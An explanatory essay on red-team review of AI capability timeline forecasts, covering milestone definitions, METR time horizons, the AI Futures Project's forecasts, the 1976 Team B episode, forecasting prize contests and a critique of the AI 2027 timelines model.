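# Red-team review of AI capability timeline forecasts

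## What a timeline forecast contains and what a red team does to it

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. Forecasters call that capability the milestone and try to define it so that people can later agree whether AI has reached it. A red team is a group that builds the strongest case it can against a judgement, whatever its members believe. Armies and computer security firms have long used red teams against their own plans and systems. A red team reviewing a timeline forecast produces a counter-case, which is a rival forecast with its own reasons and probabilities, and the original forecaster has to answer it.

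### One forecast, several dates

People usually quote a timeline forecast as a single year, and a good deal goes wrong at that point. Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, spreads belief about some milestone like this:

| Milestone arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 16% | 28% |
| 2029 | 11% | 39% |
| 2030 | 8% | 47% |
| 2031 | 6% | 53% |
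| 2032–2035 | 20% (5% a year) | 73% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% (1% a year) | 88% |
| after 2050, or never | 12% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is mid-2031, and the 10% date is autumn 2027. A newspaper could accurately report any of these, but the mode is a poor summary here because the forecaster sees only a 16% chance that the milestone will arrive in 2028.

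The date a reader needs depends on their decision. A company that needs a year to secure its systems should watch the 10% date. Someone starting a ten-year research programme cares more about the 27% chance that the milestone comes after 2035. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than an early arrival would leave, or if it has no fallback for a late one.

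The best-known confusion of this kind concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses humans. 2027 was the authors' modal year and their medians were later, but many readers took the title for the date by which they expected this to happen. The authors spelled out the difference in a note they added that November. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the team kept the earlier year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would have been annoying.

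This caused trouble nine months later, when the group behind the scenario, AI Futures Project, published a new model and several newspapers reported a large retreat. According to the group's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), reporters had compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings, and had mistaken co-author Eli Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything) had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035, which are real delays of about two and a half and three and a half years. Comparing Lifland's new median with 2027, the year in the scenario's title, would have given an apparent delay of eight years.

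### The four parts a reviewer can attack

Any published date depends on a definition of the milestone, some data, a model that turns the data into dates, and the judgement the forecaster adds to the model's output. An error in any of these changes the date, so a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will miss most of the possible sources of error.

The definition can matter more than everything else together. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for machines able to take over every human occupation. Partly for this reason the group now avoids "AGI" in its forecasts and uses narrower milestones. Three of them recur in timeline debates:

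- **Automated Coder (AC)**: AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, an AC must match the whole human coding staff working without AI, on 5% of the company's computing power.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)**: AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. It must also qualify as an AC.
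- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)**: AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's test is whether the AI, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

Even these definitions leave a reviewer something to question. A company forced to choose could prefer its AI to its engineers and still gain a lot from keeping both, so an AC need not make human coders useless. An AI could automate most remote jobs by matching the ordinary people who do them, which is easier than beating the top expert in each field.

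The definition also includes the forecast's conditions. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a leading company would develop the forecast's milestone *internally*, assuming no government or self-imposed slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption. A critic who expects regulation to delay AI by three years may therefore agree with the forecast.

#### The METR time horizon

Much of the data comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The researchers timed human professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI agents on the same set, and fitted a curve for each agent relating success to human time. In one form of that curve,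 an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task that takes a human time *t* with probability 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and succeeded inconsistently on the rest.

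The measure is weakest for frontier models, where forecasters need it most. In a January note on its limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and higher for the newest models. It also reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision. In May METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure. METR had by then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. So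 a forecaster can have a steep trend on checkable software tasks but very little evidence about research judgement, which a SAR would need.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops distinguishing between models once they approach full marks, so the research group Epoch AI combines 41 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each test is by comparing the scores of models that have taken several of them, and a model earns a higher index value by doing well on the hard ones. The value has no unit, and Epoch AI explains that it becomes concrete only when converted into the score a model at that level should get on a particular test. A single scale can also hide differences in the ability a forecast depends on. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index at 166,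 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, and that comparison is more relevant to forecasting an Automated Coder.

#### From data to dates

The forecaster has to decide what value of either measure would count as reaching the milestone, and what shape the trend takes. In the simplest model the waiting time is *D* × log₂(*H\**/*H*), where *H* is today's horizon, *H\** is the horizon that would amount to the milestone, and *D* is the doubling time. If today's horizon is 16 hours and the milestone requires one working month (about 167 hours), it is 3.4 doublings away, or two years at seven months per doubling. If it requires a hundred working years, it is 13.6 doublings away, or eight years. Nobody knows which is right. In the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether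 it would have to be a hundred years. He also reported that replacing his preferred curve, on which successive doublings get faster, with a plain exponential moved his AC date five years later, to 2034.

Forecasters then adjust the model's output using their own judgement. In the same post, Lifland moved the model's median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for shortages of training data. The forecasting group FutureSearch made a similar correction in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, from January 2032 to November 2033. Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pushed him towards earlier dates. Reviewers can argue with Lifland's reasons, but they can only ask Kokotajlo how far his private information moved him.

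Judgement also enters through the settings each person gives the model, and the spread this allows can be enormous. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shared one model and still ended up here on the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
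| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In August, the AI Futures forecasters' 10% dates were five months apart and their 90% dates were forty years apart, so a red team attacking the AI Futures forecast would first have had to specify whose forecast it meant and which end of its date range. The forecasters have since moved to earlier dates.

### What a red team does

A red team is assigned to criticize a forecast, whether or not its members disagree with it, and must finish with a number. Red teaming is easy to confuse with other kinds of criticism. A peer reviewer asks whether the work supports its conclusion, and may well decide that it does. In a premortem, the forecasters themselves imagine that the forecast has failed and write down what went wrong. In an adversarial collaboration, people who sincerely disagree run a joint study to find what would settle the matter. They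 look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a participant's conclusion.

A peer reviewer of the invented forecast above would check whether the evidence justifies a median of 2031. In a premortem, the forecaster's own team would suppose that the forecast capability still hasn't arrived in 2040 and ask why. A sceptic and the forecaster, working together, might agree on a test whose result in 2027 would change both their views. The red team would make the strongest possible case for a different median, which could be later, say 2042, or earlier, say 2028.

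Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on feedback from more than 100 people for *AI 2027* and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The prizes come closer to red teaming than the feedback does, because someone writing an alternative scenario has to commit to a view of what will happen, while someone commenting on a draft can just express doubt.

Timeline forecasts need red-team review more than most forecasts because their outcomes arrive too late to help. A rain forecast resolves the next day, and after a few hundred of them anyone can check whether it rained on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance. A timeline forecast resolves once. If the milestone comes in 2028, people who planned around a median of 2031 will learn only then that they don't have the three more years they were counting on. Even that outcome would be weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecaster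 gave a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

The forecasts change a lot in response to arguments and partial evidence. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo's median date for AGI went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. When the group rebuilt the *AI 2027* model in 2025, its median date for full coding automation was pushed back by three to five years. The group attributed more of its change of view to better modelling than to new data. This is encouraging for red teams, because they can find modelling errors without waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

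### Independent of whom, and of what

A review can be independent of a forecast in its reviewers, its evidence or its assumptions. The reviewers are independent if they didn't write the forecast and don't answer to those who did, which is what people tend to mean by an independent review. The evidence is independent if the challenge rests on data or reports that the forecast doesn't use. The assumptions are independent if the challenge doesn't rely on premises that the forecaster takes for granted. A review can easily have one kind of independence and lack the others.

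When METR tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2, the testers were independent of Anthropic, but the evidence was only partly independent. METR (2026) took no payment and wrote the first draft of the summary. However, its conclusion about the model's progress relied on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview, as well as on METR's own testing, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

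Authors who work separately can still rely on the same evidence. In November 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) and, four days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) both used the same METR report on Anthropic as evidence. If that report overstated the acceleration, the error affected both, so they are not two independent confirmations.

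Shared assumptions are harder to see, because neither side writes them down as evidence. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues estimated when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that the dates were close together. Some encouragement was justified, because the data differed. But each method only set how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an AC would need, and the same model then calculated when companies would reach that amount. A mistake about the growth of computing power would have shifted all the dates in the same direction, so they would still have agreed.

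A review starts with the choice of reviewers and a written mandate. The reviewers test the model that produced the forecast's dates and trace the evidence on both sides to its origin. They then build a counter-case, as far as they can, on evidence the forecast doesn't use. Whoever commissioned the review decides how much weight to give the challenge, considering what it still shares with the forecast. The forecaster and red team exchange arguments, the forecaster revises the forecast or explains why not, and both record probabilities that can be scored against later events.

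## Choosing the reviewers and setting their mandate

Before a review begins, whoever commissions it has to decide whether the reviewers should believe the case they make, whether they should come from the forecaster's own organisation, and whether they may argue for earlier dates as well as later ones. The commissioner also has to choose between appointing reviewers and offering a prize to anyone who can change the forecaster's mind. Most of the useful evidence on these choices comes from outside AI, from laboratory studies of groups and a Cold War intelligence exercise, though two essay competitions offered prizes for essays on AI forecasts.

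### Assigned or sincere opposition

Management researchers in the 1980s tested two ways of building disagreement into a group. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a plan without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. A red team that has to produce a counter-case is closer to dialectical inquiry.

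In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus discussion in groups of business students working on a company strategy case. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also beat devil's advocacy on the quality of the assumptions it brought to light, which is encouraging for anyone hoping that a red team will expose premises the forecaster never wrote down. Members of the consensus groups enjoyed themselves more and were more willing to accept their group's decision.

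Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* that groups using either conflict method produced significantly better work than the average of their members, while consensus groups did not. That is a modest standard, since a group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one.

Later papers also suggest that assigned opposition is better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, who pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy and found that people exposed to an advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report that both methods work better than following an unopposed expert.

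Sincere opposition seems to be better still. In an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant discussed a compensation case with three others whose arguments the experimenters had scripted. Two agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups the third argued for high compensation, and participants learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The third person used the same words either way. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for what they already believed.

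A follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real view nobody knew. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions that people came up with, the sincere dissenter did better than all three. The result for the advocate who agreed with the assigned position is awkward for red teams, because it suggests that a genuine sceptic can lose some of their effect once everyone knows they are performing a role. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

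It is unclear how far these findings carry over to expert forecasters. The experiments isolate a cause well, because when the arguments are word for word the same and only the speaker's sincerity differs, sincerity must explain the difference in results. But the participants were mostly strangers meeting a problem for the first time, whereas a professional forecaster has heard the standard objections for years and has a reputation at stake. The experimenters also measured the number of ideas or the quality of a recommendation, and a forecaster can have many good ideas and still be wrong by ten years.

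The laboratory task that most resembles forecasting, in which people learn to predict a quantity from several imperfect cues, gave the least clear results. Schweiger and Finger (1984) called the findings from that method equivocal and found signs that the order in which people heard the arguments affected the outcome. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, ran a more realistic study with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning, but it still took place in a laboratory.

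A commissioner should look first for people who actually think the forecast is wrong, and assign the role only if nobody suitable holds that view. Such people are rarely hard to find in AI. The organisers of a 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk recruited committed people from both sides. Keeping the discussion calm helps, because De Dreu and Weingart found that the benefit of prior disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies.

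### Insiders or outsiders

Outsiders can produce a bad review even when they are sincere. In 1976 the US government let a group of outsiders write a rival to its National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet nuclear forces. The Estimate was the agreed judgement of the country's intelligence agencies. Its authors became known as Team A and the outsiders as Team B.

#### Who chose Team B

The idea for a competing analysis came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board already believed that the estimates understated Soviet progress. Its chairman proposed the analysis in August 1975, but William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, put him off. The board asked again in April 1976,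 and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. Pulcini (2022), in *Breaking the ONE*, adds that President Ford was facing a challenge from hardliners in his own party when he gave in to the board.

Board members then helped to select the outsiders, who formed three panels. Two dealt with the technical questions of missile accuracy and low-altitude air defence. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, and Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Several of the outsiders had spent much of their careers inside government. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), an internal CIA review, stated that the selectors deliberately chose critics who thought Soviet aims more threatening than the agencies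 did.

#### What it was asked, and what it saw

According to Team B's report, which NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints in part, the team was to look independently at the data and determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official authors believed. Nobody asked it to determine whether a good case could be made that they were less ambitious.

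CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that on 18 August the members agreed their product would be a "lawyer's brief". Pipes remarked that the board had given them no fixed definition of their mandate, and that this was perhaps just as well. They planned to have a draft by late September, with most of them working one to three days a week.

The Team B panels had access to the same classified data as the official analysts, so they provided independent reviewers but no independent evidence. The two sides wrote separately and met formally three times after the outsiders had written first drafts. The Senate committee also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to argue with famous men.

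#### What it concluded

The objectives panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority in every branch of the military, and that its leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. It criticized the official analysts for "mirror-imaging" (assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned like American ones) and for relying on satellite photographs and intercepted signals while neglecting what Soviet officers wrote about strategy.

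The panel spent much of its effort on old estimates, some from the early 1960s. The Senate committee complained that the panel was supposed to produce alternative estimates to set beside parts of the 1976 document, as the board and Bush had agreed. A timeline red team can make the same mistake by writing at length about a forecaster's past errors and never giving a date of its own.

#### How its claims compared with later knowledge

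In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, compared Team B's claims with what historians have since learned, and judged virtually all of its criticisms of the estimate to be wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also expected a mobile anti-missile system that never appeared. It described a relentless and accelerating build-up when Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending, and they held it down for nine years. US intelligence had found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, and the panel treated the absence of evidence as ominous.

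Missile accuracy allows the cleanest comparison, because Soviet test records survive. It is usually measured as the radius within which half the warheads land, so a smaller figure means a more accurate missile. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that the official figure for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads was about 470 metres. After Team B's challenge, estimates generally assumed about 400. The Soviet records give 650 to 700, so the official figure had already overstated the missiles' accuracy and the revision overstated it further. Team B clearly pushed towards higher estimates of accuracy, but its influence on the numbers remains in dispute, because Garthoff denies that its arguments caused the later changes and credits new flight tests.

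A courteous and productive exchange between reviewers and forecasters can still make a forecast less accurate. The Senate committee singled out the technical panels for praise because of the real give-and-take between the two sides. But in September 1976, Roland Herbst of the accuracy panel had told the other outsiders that there was no data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles, and that his group still believed Soviet instruments were better than the estimate indicated.

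#### How much was the panel's fault?

The committee found that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome on objectives. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick critics when the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had misled. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking which side was right, and that the committee had refused to ask. His objection was fair, and records released since then show that Team B was wrong on the specifics.

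Some of the panel's criticism of method holds up better. The CIA's internal reviewers complained that the panel's alternative was "asserted, not documented", but after checking the estimates back to 1960, they agreed that the estimates showed mirror-imaging and made too little use of Soviet writings. Interviews with former Soviet officials, described in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, don't fully support either side. Soviet leaders understood that nuclear war would be a catastrophe but still supported preparations to fight one. A commissioner should therefore grade a red team's criticisms and its rival forecast separately, because the team can be right that a method is poor and wrong about which way the answer should move.

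#### What later evaluations found

US intelligence agencies have since made organised challenge routine, and a 2004 law passed after the failed estimates of Iraqi weapons required it. Their methods, which they call structured analytic techniques, include devil's advocacy and analysis of competing hypotheses. In the latter, analysts list rival explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them.

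The agencies have done much less to find out whether the techniques work. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found no systematic evaluation of them. In their pilot study, reports that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than other reports, although some left their key assumptions or logic unclear. Considering a broader range is useful to a forecaster whose 90% date is too early, but it doesn't show that the reports were more accurate.

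Stephen Coulthart screened a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy, brainstorming and analysis of competing hypotheses. Later reviewers agreed about the first two but found no empirical support for the third. Coulthart also found that weighing evidence properly seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a view, which is a useful warning to red teams because they tend to focus on the latter.

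#### Choosing people for a timeline review

Outsiders have no job to protect, but they can miss things any insider would know. The CIA's reviewers thought Team B had little understanding of how changes in priorities and sources had shaped the estimates. An outsider reviewing an AI timeline similarly knows little about the data inside AI companies, and may not know which parts of a published model its authors trust. In 2022, an outside red team examined the timelines of Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. That review shows that outsiders can do the job, but not that they do it better than insiders.

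It makes sense for the team to include one person who can run and alter the forecaster's model, another who knows the AI companies well, and at least two who sincerely disagree with the forecast for different reasons. The person who appoints them should have no preferred answer, or at least should write down their own median before choosing anyone, so that readers can later compare it with the reviewers' medians. In 1976 such a record would have shown that a board that thought the estimates were too low picked reviewers who thought the same.

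### One direction or both

Moynihan defended Team B's one-sided membership with a historical comparison. If the government had run a similar exercise in 1962, he suggested, it might have chosen people who had been sceptical of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. They would have been right. The trouble is that he knew this in 1978. Garthoff's account of the official record shows how often the direction of the error changed:

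| Period | What the official estimates expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | Up to 500 Soviet long-range missiles by mid-1961 | Four | Too high |
| 1963–68 | A Soviet missile force no larger than the American one | More land-based missiles than the US from 1969 | Too low |
| 1974–86 | Rapid modernisation of Soviet strategic forces | Slower modernisation than every year's estimate predicted | Too high |

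The board was reacting to the underestimates of the 1960s. By the time it got its panel, the estimates had started to come out too high, and a team told to argue only that the threat was greater could not report that.

AI timelines have swung in the same way. The AI Futures Project moved its timelines later in 2025, then earlier again during 2026. A red team appointed in early 2026 to correct the mistake everyone had just noticed would have argued for later timelines just as the forecasters were about to move theirs earlier.

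One-way review also does harm when every criticism in it is correct. Take a simple model in which the wait equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. Suppose a forecaster starts from a 16-hour time horizon, thinks a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would be enough, and uses a doubling time of seven months. Suppose the required horizon is actually one working year (2,000 hours) and the doubling time is actually four months.

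| | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| **One month is enough** | 2.0 years (original forecast) | 1.1 years |
| **One year is needed** | 4.1 years | 2.3 years (both errors corrected) |

A team told to argue for a later date reports the error in the horizon but leaves out the error in the doubling time. The forecaster accepts this valid criticism and moves the forecast from 2.0 years to 4.1, when the right answer is 2.3. The review has increased the forecast's error from about four months to almost two years. A team told to argue for an earlier date would have caused a similar error in the other direction, with a forecast of 1.1 years.

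Asking the reviewers to be fair doesn't fix this. Team B said in its report that it had made every effort to look at the evidence objectively, and it may well have done so. But if reviewers are asked whether a good case exists for one conclusion, even an honest answer won't show whether a good case exists for the opposite one.

A one-way mandate has one good use. A company deciding how soon to secure its systems mainly needs to know whether its 10% date is too late, so it could reasonably commission the best case for an early arrival. Hart made a similar distinction about the Soviet threat. He valued worst-case analysis but didn't want it to replace a judgement about what was likely. The early case should inform the 10% date, but it shouldn't change the median until somebody has made the late case with equal care.

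If the budget covers two teams, one can argue for earlier dates and the other for later ones. If it covers only one, that team should write both cases, and its members should then state their own probabilities, which may lie between the two. Stating their own probabilities also preserves some of the sincerity that Nemeth's experiments support, since a reviewer who has to argue for both 2028 and 2042 must defend at least one date they don't believe.

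### Appointment or open prize

A prize lets people volunteer whom the commissioner would never have thought of asking. The most ambitious attempt came from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which announced its AI Worldview Prize in September 2022. The fund published its own probabilities and offered to pay anyone who changed them by enough:

| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it | $1.5 million for moving it |
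|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | below 10% or above 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Losing control of AGI ruins humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | below 7% or above 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

Entries had to be original work published after the announcement, with a deadline in late December. The fund promised smaller prizes, of $15,000 or more, for useful work that did not move any probability past a threshold. The fund's staff would be judging whether their own minds had changed, so a panel of experienced forecasters was to review some of the entries and could recommend payment for arguments the staff had undervalued.

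The rules allowed arguments in both directions, but someone arguing for late AGI could win the same money with weaker evidence. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Lowering it to 10%, or 1 to 9, takes evidence 2.25 times as likely if AGI is not coming by 2043 as if it is. Raising it to 45% takes evidence about 3.3 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. An equally demanding upper threshold would have been 36%. For the top prize, the factors were roughly 8 and 12. It is unclear whether anyone at the fund intended this difference, which is easy to create by accident when setting thresholds in round percentages.

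More fundamentally, paying by size of shift rewards whatever persuades the judges today, without waiting until 2043 to see whether they moved in the right direction. An essay showing that 20% was about right could win only one of the smaller prizes, however good it was.

The scheme never produced a result. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and the fund never awarded the prizes.

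In 2023 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller replacement, the AI Worldviews Contest. It kept almost the same two questions and accepted essays published between the Future Fund's announcement and the end of May 2023. The prizes totalled $225,000, with two of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. The judges, who were Open Philanthropy staff, assessed how much an essay had informed their thinking, and no prize depended on a particular shift in their estimates. An essay could inform them by changing a central estimate, changing the shape of a distribution, or identifying a crux without changing any number. This removed the incentive to argue for extremes, but outsiders could no longer tell from the prize list how far the judges' views had shifted.

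Open Philanthropy announced six winners that September. One first prize went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, who looked at interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich soon, or to kill everyone, they would see less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher long-term rates. Real rates were low, so the three concluded that investors did not expect such AI within about thirty years. Even if markets are poor at predicting AI, the entry drew on evidence that timeline forecasters were hardly using. The contest asked about both the risk from AI and its date, but the other five winners wrote mainly about the risk.

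The usual weakness of prizes is that entrants choose what to work on, so nobody has to check the dull parts of the model. A commissioner can tell an appointed team to check them and to finish by a set date. The AI Futures Project has paid a bounty for a critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. A bounty works better for a specific error that a reader can demonstrate than for a whole rival forecast. A commissioner with a moderate budget could appoint a small team to write the counter-case and also offer bounties to anyone else who finds errors in the forecast.

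### A model mandate

The text below is for an appointed team of three to five people, with the bracketed parts to fill in:

> Build the strongest case that [forecaster]'s forecast of [milestone], as published on [date], is too early, and the strongest case that it is too late. Give the 10%, 50% and 90% dates that follow from each case. Then each member should separately give and sign their own dates. You may see all the data and code behind the forecast. Mark every argument that relies on them, and look for evidence that the forecaster did not use. Criticise only this forecast, not its predecessors. Deliver your report within eight weeks. The forecaster will reply in writing, and [commissioner] will publish the report and the reply together. Your fee does not depend on whether the forecast changes, or in which direction.

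## Testing the model behind the dates

Reviewers with access to a forecaster's code can start with the model, because errors there are the easiest to prove. The best-documented test of a timeline model is an uncommissioned critique of the one published with *AI 2027*. A computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal wrote it in their spare time, claiming no expertise in AI, and published it in June 2025. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) argued that the model had a questionable structure, little support from data, and a write-up that misdescribed parts of the code. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for factual errors before it came out.

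### Two routes to a superhuman coder

The model forecast the date of a milestone called the superhuman coder (SC), which is somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder (AC). An SC can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the SC as it has human research engineers. Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic estimated that date in two ways.

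The simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts from 15 minutes, the length of task that the best public model of March 2025 completed 80% of the time. The forecaster chooses a doubling time, with 4.5 months as the central guess, and the horizon at which an AI would count as an SC. Lifland set this horizon at ten working years and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The model calculates how long the doublings needed to reach that horizon would take, adds about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released. It then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way. The program repeats this many times with inputs drawn at random from the forecaster's ranges, and the spread of results is the forecast.

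The forecaster also has to say whether the doubling time will stay the same. AI 2027 offered three possibilities: exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long; superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before; and growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer. Lifland gave these probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

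The authors preferred the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks built by METR. The forecaster then lists what such an AI would still lack and guesses how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each gap would take to close. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch filled in the same list:

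| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take a human about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 14.7 |
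| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **74.6** |

Lifland's version gave a median of December 2028 and FutureSearch's gave 2032. Both versions had the same structure, so the gap comes entirely from their inputs. The ranges around those inputs were also huge. Lifland's 80% range for the first row ran from 2 to 144 months.

titotal had little to say about the individual gaps, except that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet and nobody can check them. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more pointed objection: people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. The reply there was that earlier benchmarks had more obviously been a long way from the real job. Both could be true, and the row for anything the list has missed is where a forecaster has to allow for it. FutureSearch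 allowed almost three times as much as Lifland.

### Running the code and reading the write-up beside it

The program was only about 300 lines long, so titotal could compare all of it with the published description. The two differed in several places.

The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and showed AI matching the best human at some point between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation did not use this result, though a reader would assume it did. titotal found no function in the code that used RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had instead entered their own ranges for the date: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland explained that the fitted curve had informed his estimate.

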